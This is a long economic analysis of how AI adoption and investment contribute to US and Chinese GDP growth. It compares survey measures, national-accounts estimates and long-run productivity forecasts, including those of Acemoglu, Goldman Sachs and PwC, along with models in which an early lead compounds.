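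The Census figures are the best evidence on American firms, because the bureau asked the same question each time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) draw on this survey. AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or half a percentage point a month, which is steady but not explosive growth. The table has no equivalent Chinese figure, so the survey can't show which country is ahead.

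### Why the figures can't be compared directly

Estimates of AI use in the United States alone range from 18% to 65%. That range is wider than the gap between the two countries in any of these surveys, so an analyst who took each country's figure from a different survey could make either country the leader. For example, China seems far ahead if SAS's figure of 83% for Chinese organisations is compared with another source's 22% for American firms. But SAS put the American figure at 65%, so most of the apparent gap comes from mixing the two sources.

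Survey results can depend heavily on the size of the firms included. Suppose an economy has ten firms with 500 employees each and 90 firms with ten employees each, and only the large firms use AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but they employ 85% of the workers. A survey that includes many small businesses will report much lower adoption than one that mostly reaches large companies, even if both are accurate. Firms interested in technology may also be more willing to answer a software company's survey, which would raise the reported adoption rate further.

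Surveys of people and surveys of firms measure different things. An employee may use a chatbot without telling the employer, so the person counts as a user but the firm doesn't. A firm may count as a user because one department has bought a licence, even though most of its staff never open the program.

The percentages in the table don't measure how much work people do with AI. Suppose 60% of workers in one country use AI for 2% of their hours, and 25% of workers in another use it for 8% of theirs. An ordinary adoption survey would put the first country far ahead, even though its workers use AI for 1.2% of all working hours, compared with 2% in the second.

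Industrial AI is particularly easy to miss. If a factory installs cameras that detect faulty parts, hundreds of workers may benefit from AI without using it themselves, and Microsoft's measure would leave most of them out. Since China puts a lot of effort into manufacturing, surveys of individual users probably understate its use of AI.

### What a comparable measure would need

A fair comparison would use the same survey questions in both countries in the same month, with random samples of firms of every size. It would weight each firm by its number of employees and report results by industry, because China has a larger manufacturing sector. It would count American use of Chinese models as American adoption. It would measure depth of use by the share of working hours that involves AI, and by whether the AI can read the firm's own records or control its machines.

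The simplest first step would be for a Chinese survey organisation to copy the Census Bureau's question and sampling method. That would show whether more or less than 22% of Chinese firms use AI, but not how much they do with it. Repeating the survey would matter as much as the first result, because Ding's theory is about which country spreads a technology faster over many years.

Without such a survey, the evidence supports only narrower comparisons. China almost certainly has more AI users in total and has more factory robots, even after adjusting for population. American firms are better equipped to use AI in office work and health care, where it depends on digital records. The evidence doesn't support Rudd's claim that China is far ahead overall. The American advantage described in *Foreign Affairs* is mainly in the conditions for using AI, so it may not yet have led to more use.

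## What AI already adds to American and Chinese growth

AI can raise a country's GDP before it makes anyone there more productive, because building data centres and making equipment for them both count towards GDP. Estimates of how much of American growth comes from this activity range from almost none to nine-tenths. China invests much less in AI at home, but its factories earn a lot from worldwide demand for AI hardware. Which country seems to gain more depends largely on whether an economist counts those earnings.

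### How AI spending enters GDP

One way to calculate GDP is to add up spending on final goods and services:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. The first three include goods made abroad, so statisticians subtract imports to leave only what the country itself produced.

Suppose an American company builds a data centre, spending $40 on construction and other local work and $60 on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $60, so American GDP rises by $40. The other $60 counts towards GDP in the countries that made the servers. If a factory in Vietnam assembled them using $10 of Chinese parts, China's GDP would rise by $10 through its exports.

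GDP calculations subtract imported AI equipment as an import but also count it as investment, or as inventory if nobody has installed it yet, so the two entries cancel out. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* misreads the subtraction. It cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. In the example above, a newspaper making the same mistake could report that imports had reduced American GDP by $60 when GDP had risen by $40.

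Growth also depends on the change in spending, not its level. In an economy of $10,000, the first data centre adds 0.4 percentage points to growth. If the company spends another $100 the next year, GDP stays at its new level and AI adds nothing to growth. To add another $40, the company would have to spend $200 that year.

Once a data centre is running, the services it sells enter GDP separately. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that a household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, a foreign company's use of an American data centre as an export, and the training of a new model as investment. But if an American carmaker buys the same subscription, it counts as an input to making cars and doesn't add to GDP directly.

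The three Bank of Italy economists think these services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment itself. A rack of Nvidia chips that costs $4.5 million to install rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year at quoted prices. Their estimate assumes that data centres are fully used and that a large share of the services goes to final users. Households can't be buying much of this output yet, since bank data cited in Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* show that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month.

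### The dispute over American growth

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to use broader categories that include it. Jason Furman of Harvard produced the best-known estimate in September 2025. He found that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, according to *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

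The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) gives 1.3% for the same six months. This is an annualized rate, the growth that would result if the pace continued for a full year, so the actual addition to GDP by midyear was about 0.65%.

The two estimates are closer than they look. The American economy grew at an annualized rate of about 1.6% over those six months, so Furman's 92% amounts to about 1.5 percentage points of growth. The share is so high mainly because the rest of the economy was barely growing. In the third quarter, when growth reached 4.3%, the same 1.5 points would have been 35% of the total.

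Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, made a similar calculation for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covering hardware, software, research and data centres. They found that AI contributed 0.97 percentage points to growth over the first three quarters of 2025, according to O'Trakoun (2026) in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*. Growth averaged about 2.5% in those quarters, so AI's share was about 39%. Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year* also gives 39%, but for the third quarter alone, which is probably the wrong period.

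Subtracting imports makes AI's contribution much smaller. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment added more than a percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points after. Net of imports, it added 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that it accounted for around 20% of growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures give about 15%.

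Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, went further and said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. He thinks much of the spending adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead.

In later estimates, AI's contribution to American growth varies widely from one quarter to the next. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. Axios (2026) reports the resulting contributions as 0.14 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.73 points in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of that quarter's growth. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, by the economist Menzie Chinn (2026) on Econbrowser, finds that the contributions of AI-related investment and imports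 roughly cancelled out in the third quarter of 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | Information-processing equipment and software | First half of 2025 | 92%, or about 1.5 points |
| Council of Economic Advisers | AI-related investment | First half of 2025 | 1.3 points |
| Rubinton and Patro | Hardware, software, research and data centres | First three quarters of 2025 | 39%, or 0.97 points |
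| Carpinelli and colleagues | Technology investment, less imports | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.2–0.6 points a quarter |
| Hatzius, in Gizmodo | AI investment, allowing for imports | 2025 | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | Software, data centres, power and computers, adjusted for trade | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | The same | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points |
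| Knightley | Computers, software and data centres, less net imports | Second quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | 36% |

The choice of categories also affects the estimate, though less than imports do. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, points out that information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Before subtracting imports, AI accounts for 50% of growth in the year to mid-2026 on his broadest measure and 44% on a stricter list of categories. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of the income American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad, which would understate AI's contribution.

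The most reasonable estimate seems to be that AI contributed between a fifth and a third of American growth across 2025 and early 2026. Hatzius's figure fits some quarters, and Furman's measures how much of the rise in demand came from technology, which is a different quantity.

None of these figures measures how much slower the economy would have grown without AI. Furman thought that without it, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth in other industries might have made up about half the difference. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes businesses that can't find construction workers, and notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Tariffs and high interest rates could also explain part of that fall.

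AI has also supported consumption, because rising technology shares make their owners richer. Knightley estimates the extra spending at about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. But that increase has built up since late 2022, so it can't simply be added to one year's growth.

### Two comparisons of China and the United States

In November 2026, a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, projected that AI investment would add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American growth that year and less than 0.4 points to Chinese growth. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* also reports the team's AI spending totals of $840 billion in the United States and $220 billion in China.

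The forecasting firm Capital Economics had published what looks like the opposite result in July. *AI now a key driver of growth* (Shearing, 2026) attributed more than half of China's second-quarter growth to AI, "directly or indirectly", and about a third of American growth over the past year.

Some of the conflict disappears when both countries' figures cover a year. Capital Economics compared the second quarter with the first and found that more than half of China's growth came from AI. Sing Tao Headline's *AI成中国新增长引擎 贡献GDP增长三分一 专家料助经济保持韧性* (2026) reports that electronics and information technology contributed 1.4 points of China's 4.3% growth from a year earlier, or about a third, the same share as in the United States.

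However, equal shares of growth can amount to different contributions in percentage points. If the American economy had grown by 2.5%, a third of that would be about 0.8 points, well below China's 1.4. The China Finance 40 Forum team estimates that the United States is far ahead in points, so the estimates still disagree.

Most of that difference comes from what each group counted. The Chinese team looked at companies' capital spending. Capital Economics started from the output of whole industries, which includes servers and components that China exports. That output also includes ordinary phones and software that have little to do with AI, so 1.4 points probably overstates AI's contribution.

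| Source | What it counts | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Finance 40 Forum team, in The Korea Times | Growth in AI capital spending | 2026 | Under 0.4 points | Nearly 1.3 points |
| Shearing | AI-related activity, direct and indirect | China: second quarter of 2026; US: past year | Over half | About a third |
| Capital Economics, in Sing Tao Headline | Output of electronics and information technology | Second quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | 1.4 points, about a third | – |
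| Carpinelli and colleagues | Output of technology industries | First half of 2025 | – | About 0.6 points, or 40% |

The last row is the closest American equivalent to the Capital Economics figure for China, since both add up what industries produce. It covers an earlier period and somewhat different industries, but the comparison suggests that technology industries contributed a similar share of growth in both countries.

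The Chinese team's figures aren't fully comparable either. Its American growth figure covers only the major cloud providers, while its Chinese figure covers all companies. The $220 billion for China also includes $60 billion for training and running models. If the $840 billion for the United States is capital spending alone, it is fairer to compare it with the remaining $160 billion, which puts China's spending at 19% of the American figure instead of 26%.

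The team probably didn't subtract imports from the American figure. Lichtenberg quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that the largest technology companies were spending nearly $400 billion a year on data centres and related items in autumn 2025. An increase from there to $840 billion would be about 1.5% of a $30 trillion economy, which is close to the team's 1.3 points with no imports subtracted. The Federal Reserve economists estimate that trade cancelled out about 80% of the gross contribution in late 2025 and 40% in early 2026. At those rates, 1.3 points would shrink to between 0.3 and 0.8. China's figure would also shrink if the team subtracted the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy.

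Another Chinese estimate supports the team's low figure for China. In Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China’s GDP Growth* (2026), Lu Zhe of Soochow Securities applies the American method, which combines AI investment with AI-related imports, and gets about 0.3 percentage points for both 2025 and 2026. When he also traces AI's effects through supplier industries, he gets 0.4–0.5 points for 2026. So domestic AI investment probably adds 0.3 to 0.4 points to Chinese growth, and the much higher figures for China depend on exports and counting whole industries.

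### China as a supplier of other countries' AI

Chinese exports of AI-related products rose by 37% in the first four months of 2026, to 1.5 trillion yuan, and made up 44% of all export growth, according to Lu. The investment bank CICC estimated that these exports contributed 1.1 percentage points to growth in the same months. Investor.bg's *AI е двигателят, който предпазва китайската икономика от твърдо кацане* says this was growth in nominal GDP, which includes price rises. Chip prices have risen sharply, so the increase in what China produced was smaller.

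CICC also seems to have counted the full value of the exports. Lu's figures imply extra sales of about 400 billion yuan, or roughly 0.9% of four months' output in an economy that produces about 140 trillion yuan a year. If imported chips and other components accounted for half the value of those sales, China's gain would be half as large, but still at least as large as the gain from domestic AI investment.

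Some of this demand comes from the United States. Bloomberg Economics estimates that about a quarter of American AI spending ends up abroad and increases trade within Asia. China receives only part of that money, and the servers Americans import come largely from Mexico and Vietnam. A Chinese factory that supplies parts or power equipment earns the same amount whether the data centre runs the world's best model or one that is six months behind.

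Supplying hardware also makes China's growth depend on how much foreign companies spend on AI. Julian Evans-Pritchard of Capital Economics expects AI to support Chinese growth into 2027, but warns that the country would be vulnerable if the global investment boom ended. Even if American companies kept buying the same amount of hardware each year, Chinese exports to them would stop growing. China has few other sources of growth to replace those exports, because falling house prices have weakened construction.

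### An investment boom is no proof of higher productivity

The United States leads China in AI investment, even after allowing for imports. Data centres add to the capital stock, but they raise total factor productivity only if firms put them to good use.

AI has not clearly raised productivity growth in the United States yet. Output per hour rose by 2.5% over the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 1.6% over the past two decades. But Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, finds that total factor productivity has hardly changed, Axios reports. He attributes the faster growth to heavier use of existing factories, hotels and servers. Productivity is growing faster in industries that use a lot of AI, but this was already true before the pandemic. Soto and colleagues also find that productivity trends have been fairly consistent over time in industries with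 high, medium and low exposure to AI.

The Council of Economic Advisers overlooks this distinction when it says that 1.3% from investment seems to rule out the lowest long-run forecasts of AI's effect on GDP. Those forecasts concern what firms gain from using AI, and a company can spend heavily on data centres that never earn back their cost. Similarly, a Chinese factory that makes servers adds to GDP whether or not it uses AI. Shearing thinks most of the productivity gains are still to come in both countries.

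## Growth forecasts that depend on adoption

Most long-run forecasts of AI's effect on GDP exclude data centre construction and estimate how much AI will lower the cost of ordinary work. In these forecasts, a country gains from using AI regardless of who developed it. Estimates of the extra productivity growth in the United States range from less than 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year because forecasters disagree about how much work AI will change and how soon.

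### The task-based formula

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks and applies Hulten's theorem, an accounting rule that converts savings on particular tasks into total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP gain = share of output in the tasks AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

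If bookkeeping makes up 5% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 1% less, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 1%. This is a one-time gain. If firms take ten years to adopt the technology, it adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over that decade.

Acemoglu took his inputs from other researchers' studies and explained them in an interview with Nathan and Grimberg (2024), in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs publication for investors:

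1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Firms would find it worth paying to automate only 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of labour costs in the affected tasks. This is the average from two experiments, one with call-centre workers and one with people doing writing tasks.
4. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%.

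Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because he expects AI to save less on tasks that are hard to learn. He expects GDP to rise by more, 0.9%, because higher productivity also encourages investment.

He left out a third experiment because its task was unusually simple. Programmers with an AI assistant saved 56% in that experiment, and including it would have raised the average labour saving to about 37% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%. The 23% in the second step matters much more. If firms automated every task that AI could affect, the TFP gain would be 2.9%.

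### From Acemoglu's figure to Goldman Sachs's

In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years. Using a US government database of more than 900 occupations, they classed 13 of its 39 types of work activity as suitable for AI. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on the database's seven-point difficulty scale, such as working out the interest cost of financing a building, but couldn't replace people who work mainly outdoors or with their hands. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of American work.

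The productivity gain then comes from two groups. About 7% of workers lose their jobs to AI, and most find new, slightly less productive jobs. Another 63% keep their jobs and become more productive, at about the rate found in studies of early AI adopters. The remaining 30% notice little change.

By 2024 Joseph Briggs expected productivity to rise 9% over the following decade, according to Nathan and Grimberg. Goldman's economists didn't use Acemoglu's formula, but putting their numbers into it shows where the two forecasts differ.

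| Inputs | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Acemoglu's, if firms automate every exposed task | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Goldman's share of tasks, Acemoglu's saving | 25% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Goldman's share, with the saving needed to reach 9% | 25% | 36% | 9% |

The share of tasks accounts for most of the difference. The 36% in the last row overstates how much Goldman expects firms to save on each task, because its forecast also includes new kinds of work for people AI has replaced. Goldman also measures output per worker, which rises with investment as well as with TFP.

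Briggs admits that many tasks aren't yet worth automating but expects costs to fall, as they usually do with new technologies. Acemoglu replies that new tasks and products are "not a law of nature". His doubt that models would improve as quickly as the industry expected has held up poorly, since the best models have improved faster since 2024 than before. His 23% figure is also dated, because it comes from a study of computer vision, and language models have become much cheaper to use. AI will probably affect more than 4.6% of tasks by the mid-2030s.

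Acemoglu's low figure for the whole economy has held up better. In March 2026, Goldman itself found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but a gain of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). That gain is close to Acemoglu's 27%. The two findings are compatible because a large saving on a small share of tasks hardly changes the total.

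Better models can raise the cost saving as well as the share of tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates this effect from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It replaces Acemoglu's 27% with a projected productivity effect of 175.1%, then multiplies this by 19.9% of tasks and a 57% labour share. The result is a gain of about 20% over ten years.

That figure is too high. The calculation leaves out Acemoglu's 23%, so it assumes that firms will find every exposed task worth automating. It also treats a 175% rise in output per hour as a 175% cost saving, although no cost can fall by more than 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 36% as much time for each task, a saving of 64%. Using 64% lowers the gain to about 7%, and also including Acemoglu's 23% lowers it to 1.7%.

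### China and the United States by the same method

Goldman Sachs economists extended their US estimate to other countries mainly by adjusting for the jobs people do. They estimate that if every country adopted AI widely over ten years, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.5 percentage points in the United States and by 0.7–1.3 points in most emerging economies, where more people work in farming and construction.

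China fits this pattern. Farming, manufacturing and construction provide about half of its jobs, compared with 19% in the United States. Finance, professional services and similar fields, where AI can do more of the work, provide less than 3% of Chinese jobs and 14% of American ones.

After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of AI's contribution to Chinese growth in 2030 from 0.1 percentage points to 0.2–0.3. This is much lower than the 0.7–1.3 points for emerging economies because that range is a yearly average over a decade of widespread adoption. The estimate for China describes only 2030, when Goldman expects a little over 30% adoption there. Over the full ten years, Goldman expects AI to raise Chinese GDP by 8%, or about 0.8 points a year, which is within the range for emerging economies.

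The American figures differ in the same way. Goldman forecasts that AI will add only 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2034, compared with 0.2 in the more advanced emerging economies. Besides slow adoption, its economists give two reasons for forecasting less than 1.5 points. Their ordinary forecasts already include some technological progress, which they don't want to count twice, and productivity growth tends to slow as countries develop.

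Comparing 1.5 points for the United States with 0.3 for China would therefore mean comparing an economy that uses AI widely with one that has only begun to. Over the same stage of adoption, Goldman expects a gain of 15% in the United States and 8% in China, so the US gain is about twice as large.

Goldman changed its forecast because DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model, made faster adoption likely. Its economists had previously expected 10–20% adoption by 2030. At the same time, they lowered their estimate of the ten-year gain from 9% to 8% after looking at Chinese employment in more detail. Goldman did not separately account for a narrower gap between Chinese and American models, and it left its forecast for actual Chinese GDP growth unchanged.

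### Why PwC had China gaining most

In *Sizing the prize* (2017), by contrast, the consultancy PwC forecast a larger gain for China, with AI making its GDP up to 26% higher in 2030 and North America's 14.5% higher. PwC expected North America to gain sooner because its firms were more ready to adopt AI, but expected China to pull ahead later.

China came first because the forecast assumed that AI would bring large gains in manufacturing, which makes up an unusually large part of the Chinese economy. Goldman instead expects countries with many factory workers to gain less, because it estimates that in the United States AI can take over 46% of office and administrative work but only 9% of factory production work.

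PwC wrote five years before ChatGPT and considered robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines as well as software. Goldman looked at generative AI, which works mostly with text, images and code. When its economists also assumed that AI could work with robots to automate physical tasks, the share of American work AI could do rose from 25% to 35%. They did not publish a matching figure for China, but the increase should be larger there, since more of its workers do such tasks.

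Which country gains more from widespread adoption may therefore depend on whether AI becomes good at physical work. So far Goldman's assumption fits the evidence better, because generative AI has spread mainly through offices and software. China's lead in making robots would become much more valuable if AI came to be widely used for physical work.

The main forecasts measure different things, so the figures in the last column can't all be ranked against each other.

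| Forecast | Country | What it measures | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | TFP, total over ten years | 0.53–0.66% |
| Penn Wharton | United States | Productivity and GDP, total by 2035 | 1.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel | Not specific to one country | TFP growth per year | 0.5–1.3 points |
| OECD | Countries with many exposed jobs | Labour productivity growth per year, for ten years | 0.4–1.3 points |
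| Goldman Sachs | United States | Labour productivity growth per year, with widespread adoption | 1.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Most emerging economies | The same | 0.7–1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | China | Contribution in 2030 | 0.2–0.3 points |
| PwC | China | GDP, total by 2030 | Up to 26% |
| PwC | North America | The same | 14.5% |

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's two factors with newer data and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects a gain of only 3.7% by 2075, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), which also summarises estimates by the OECD and by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

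### What a frontier lead is worth in these forecasts

None of these forecasts includes a variable for which country leads at the frontier. A lead can affect their results only through access to good models, the price of using those models and the speed of adoption.

Access matters because a better model can do harder tasks. In Goldman's scenarios, AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to American productivity growth if it can only skim a short article for its main point, and 2.9 if it can analyse the cost of medical care in every American hospital. If Chinese firms could never use the more capable models, they would lose most of the possible gain. But they currently get similar models roughly four to nine months later, and can rent or download some American ones in the meantime.

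Acemoglu's estimate was low because it assumed that few tasks would be worth automating, and that number depends on price. A cheap model slightly behind the frontier may therefore do more for GDP than an expensive one at the frontier, especially in tasks that both can do. American firms can also use cheap Chinese models, so China isn't the only country that benefits from them.

Countries can lose most from slow adoption. Goldman finds that the yearly boost would be about half as large if adoption took 20 years instead of ten. If China's gain is 8%, as Goldman estimates, taking 20 years would leave Chinese GDP about 4% lower after the first ten, while starting six months late would leave it only about 0.4% lower.

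Even the American gain may be years away. Productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer began about 20 years after the inventions, when roughly half of American businesses had adopted them. Goldman assumes that its ten-year AI boom will begin at the same level of adoption. If adoption continues at the pace shown in the US Census Bureau's latest figures, half of American firms would use AI in early 2031.

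### A simulation that includes the gap between models

One model of the two economies does have a term for the American lead. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate Chinese and American output over 20 years. Both work at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. In the version that gives China its best results, AI agents produce goods and services on their own:

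Y = φ_H × N^α × [(1 − ω)R]^(1−α) + φ_A × A^α × [ωR(1 + δs)]^(1−α)

The first term is the output of N human workers, and the second is the output of A AI agents. R is the country's capital, and ω is the share of it that the agents use. s rises from 0 to 1 as AI matures, and δ determines how much more output the agents then get from their capital. φ_H and φ_A are the basic efficiency of people and agents, and α is the weight of labour.

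The American lead affects the forecast through the efficiency parameter φ_A. China's φ_A equals the American value divided by 1 + Δ, where Δ is the average lead of American models on four benchmarks. The lead was 21.7% at the end of 2023, which gives China an efficiency of 565, compared with 688 for the United States. A year later the lead had fallen to 3.4%, which raises China's efficiency to 665.

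When AI only assists human workers, the United States benefits more throughout the simulation. When AI agents work independently, China's output grows faster, and Qian and Liu conclude that China's output could eventually overtake America's. China gains the most in their simulation when AI agents become both more numerous and better.

These results depend on assumptions that strongly favour China. Qian and Liu keep the American φ_A at 688 for the whole period while China's catches up. The curve they fit to the 2023 and 2024 gap figures falls almost to zero by the end of 2025, but Chinese models were still about eight months behind on Epoch's index at that point. They also assume that China will add agents at an accelerating rate, based on its industrial robot installations, which are a poor guide to the number of software agents.

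A bigger problem is how the paper sets the efficiency of AI agents. It calculates how much each country would have produced in 2019 if people had been as efficient as in 2010, and attributes the rest of actual output to AI. By that method, AI produced about 40% of China's GDP and 30% of America's in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Much of that output came from better education and management, ordinary technology and rising prices. The simulation is useful for showing how a lead could enter a growth model, but its forecast that China might overtake the United States deserves little confidence.

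Even in this model, closing the gap raises Chinese output and leaves American output unchanged, so a lead doesn't let the United States take anything away from China.

### What economists expected in 2026

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, which is slightly more optimistic than the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run.

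The economists forecast modest growth without assuming that AI would stagnate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that they gave a 47% chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days. They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work. They attributed their growth forecasts to slow adoption, an ageing population, trade conflicts and shortages of chips and energy.

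In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in 2050. At that rate, the American economy would be about 25% larger by then than at 2.5%. But the economists were very unsure, and their 80% range for growth ran from 1% to 7%.

The respondents disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI would improve. People who agree on how capable AI will become can therefore still expect very different growth, which is a reason not to infer economic gains directly from a lead in models. The survey is of limited use here because it covered only the United States and its scenarios describe what AI can do, whichever country develops it. It also ended before most of the strongest models of 2026 came out, and some respondents may have raised their forecasts since.

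A few economists expect AI to automate research itself, which could make growth far faster than any of these forecasts allow.

### How far AI could change relative GDP

Forecasters disagreed widely about when China's GDP might overtake America's even before they took AI into account. In December 2022 Goldman Sachs expected it to happen around 2035. In 2023 Bloomberg Economics delayed its date to the mid-2040s, citing China's property slump and weak confidence, and expected China's lead to be narrow and brief. Both forecasts use market exchange rates. China's economy is already larger when adjusted for its lower prices.

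The following table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that China's GDP is 65% of America's, and that without AI, China's economy would grow by 4% a year and America's by 2%. It also assumes that AI contributes to growth for only ten years and that exchange rates don't change.

| AI's yearly contribution | China's GDP as a share of America's after ten years | Years until China overtakes |
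|---|---|---|
| None in either country | 79% | 22 |
| US 1.5 points, China 0.3 | 70% | 28 |
| US 1.5 points, China 0.8 | 74% | 26 |
| US 0.3 points, China 1.3 | 87% | 17 |
| 1.5 points in both, but China starts six months late | 78% | 22 |

The second row uses Goldman's mismatched figures, so it is an extreme case in America's favour. The third uses Goldman's estimates for the same stage of adoption. The fourth holds only if American firms adopt AI slowly while Chinese firms adopt it quickly, or if AI brings its main gains in factories, as PwC assumed.

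Unequal adoption moves the ratio by up to nine points in either direction, while a six-month delay moves it by about one point and hardly changes the date of overtaking.

China's growth rate without AI matters about as much as AI does. If that rate were 3% instead of 4% and AI had no effect, China's economy would reach 72% of the size of the US economy in ten years and overtake it in 44. Goldman expects China's working-age population to shrink by as much as a quarter over the next 25 years, so 4% growth would be hard to sustain for two decades. AI and robots could replace some of the missing workers, but only if Chinese employers adopt them widely.

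## Growth forecasts in which an early lead compounds

When AI brings a one-time gain in productivity, a country that starts six months late loses well under 1% of GDP and soon catches up. A head start would be worth far more if each advance made the next one come faster, which could happen in two ways. AI could speed up AI research, so the country with the best models would also improve them fastest. Or AI and robots could replace workers almost completely, so a country could spend its output on robots and data centres that produce more output, and its economy would grow faster as it got larger.

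The economic version of the frontier-race framing depends on at least one of these processes. Without any of them, a country whose models are a few months ahead gains only a few months of ordinary growth.

### What a lag is worth

Suppose the American and Chinese economies follow the same path, but China reaches each point on it L years later. If output grows at a constant rate g, American output at time t is Y₀e^(gt) and Chinese output is Y₀e^(g(t − L)). Dividing American output by Chinese output gives

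ratio = e^(gL)

For a lag of half a year, the ratio is 1.015 if both economies grow at 3% a year, 1.16 at 30% and 1.65 at 100%. These are continuously compounded rates, so at 100% output doubles about every eight months. Faster growth makes the same lag a larger percentage gap in output, but the gap stays constant for as long as growth stays at g, because the date t cancels out of the ratio.

The leader does keep pulling ahead if growth accelerates without limit. Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. American output then follows

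Y = 1 / (k(T − t))

where k is a constant and T is the date at which output would become infinite. China would reach that point at T + L, so

ratio = (T − t + L) / (T − t)

and this grows without bound as t nears T.

| Time left until T | American growth rate at that moment | American output relative to Chinese, with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% a year | 1.05 |
| 5 years | 20% | 1.1 |
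| 1 year | 100% | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 200% | 2 |
| 1 month | 1,200% | 7 |

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the formula could hold only until energy, land or some other input ran short. If both countries then stopped growing at the same level of output, China would reach that level six months after the United States and the gap would close. For the gap to last, the leader would have to use its advantage while it had it, for example by taking resources that the follower needs.

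L is also a lag in output, whereas the measured lag of roughly four to nine months is between models. The lag in output would be longer than that if Chinese firms were slower than American firms to put new models to work, and shorter if they were quicker.

### The White House's second Great Divergence

In its January 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, the US president's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The first was the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, after centuries in which most economies had grown at a similarly slow rate. The council ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, with China second and the European Union third.

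The estimates it collects of AI's effect on GDP run from 1% to "more than 45 percent". Oxford Economics expects AI to raise US GDP by 1.8–4% after eight years, and McKinsey expects it to raise world GDP by 2.4–4.1% in the long run. The highest ten-year estimate, from a Bank for International Settlements paper, is 20–45% for the United States if AI affects every industry.

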